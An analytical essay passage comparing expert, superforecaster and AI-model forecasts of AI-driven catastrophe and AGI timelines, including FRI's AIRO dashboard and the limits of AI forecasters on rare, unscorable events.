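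Experts and superforecasters roughly agree on some AI risks. FRI asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The death threshold is about 16 million times lower than the one for catastrophe. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, whereas in the XPT the experts were more worried. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, both of which are easy to imagine without a theory of what goals an AI might have.

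Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The suspension didn't meet the forecast's terms, because Anthropic had already released both models. It is still modest evidence for the sceptics' view that governments will step in when they see danger, although stopping foreigners from using a model is different from stopping a model that resists control.

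Experts and superforecasters are now close on timing too. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published in June 2026, FRI asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, a very small gap for a question like this. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, so anyone who thinks it might not should have a later median overall. In the XPT, by contrast, the superforecasters had expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal five years later than the experts did.

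Individuals still give much higher estimates in public. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of doom at 10%. FRI cites a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The linked article calls this his "p-doom", a loose term that can also cover disasters short of extinction. If he meant extinction, and "the next few decades" ends around 2050, his estimate is more than 12 times the LEAP median for an event that kills at least a tenth as many people.

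Statements like these are a poor measure of the spread, because journalists have little reason to report a risk estimate of 0.01%, but they do show that informed people still disagree widely. The LEAP medians can't show whether the spread has narrowed. To find out, FRI would have to ask the same people the XPT's questions again and publish the individual answers.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. The index combines many tests into a measure of general ability. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. FRI can ask the models hundreds of questions without the fatigue that human forecasters would face, and can repeat the exercise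 whenever the news changes.

The dashboard also covers smaller harms from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and misaligned AI. These forecasts include economic damage and illness as well as deaths, so $220 billion in damage can meet a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

These are the models' forecasts from 10 September 2026, beside the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions a few months earlier.

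| Event | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models forecast a higher risk of AI catastrophe than the experts did. For a catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four forecasts were therefore within a factor of 1.7 of each other, which is close for a question on which people can differ by orders of magnitude.

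This would be impressive if the models had reached their answers independently. But OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other two, and all four learned from much of the same text. If any two models' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* models gives about the same accuracy as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for questions like these. If it were 0.8, the four models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Taking a median instead of an average doesn't get rid of the problem.

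The models may also be repeating human estimates. Kauk raised the same doubt in a survey of 241 models. The models' training text probably includes the XPT's published results, and their 12.3% estimate for 2100 is almost the same as the XPT experts' 12%, though that could be a coincidence. Someone could test this by training a model on text without any published risk estimates and checking whether it still gave a similar answer.

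The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on *ForecastBench* (2024), a set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about future events. FRI replaces the questions regularly, and nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. In 2024, expert human forecasters beat the best model. FRI reports that a model matched superforecasters in July 2026.

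Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He adds that these are usually specialised models, and that general chatbots are about six months behind.

Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden so that the bots can't copy them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and they still led individual bots on a later leaderboard. Many earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

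Even a model that beats every human on ordinary questions might be bad at estimating the risk of catastrophe. Questions about elections, sport or prices recur in similar forms, and the answers come soon enough for forecasters and developers to learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such feedback about extinction. Different small probabilities also get nearly the same score under the usual scoring methods, so a model could rank first while being wrong about rare events by a factor of a hundred. Among the XPT's human forecasters, accuracy on near-term questions showed no connection with estimates of the larger risks, and there is no obvious reason to expect one in AI models.

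Forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires two things that AI forecasters do relatively badly. The first is conditional forecasting, or estimating how likely one event is if another happens. A forecaster needs this to judge what powerful AI would do if someone built it. When FRI tested conditional forecasting about a year before Alexander wrote, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought the models had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

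The second is AI progress, which Alexander says both human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Repeated misses in the same direction are less likely to be bad luck than a single surprise of that size.

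AIRO's figures give some idea of how much underestimating AI progress might matter. FRI had each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, and then assume a result at the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under that assumption, the models' combined estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the models are underestimating AI progress again, their conditional forecasts imply that their estimate of the risk is too low, though not by much.

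FRI is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play on many times and count how often each result follows. Comparing the forecasts with these counts should show whether the AI systems can handle questions about cause and effect. The test will be less informative about extinction, because the game has fixed rules, while much of the disagreement about AI is over what the rules would be.
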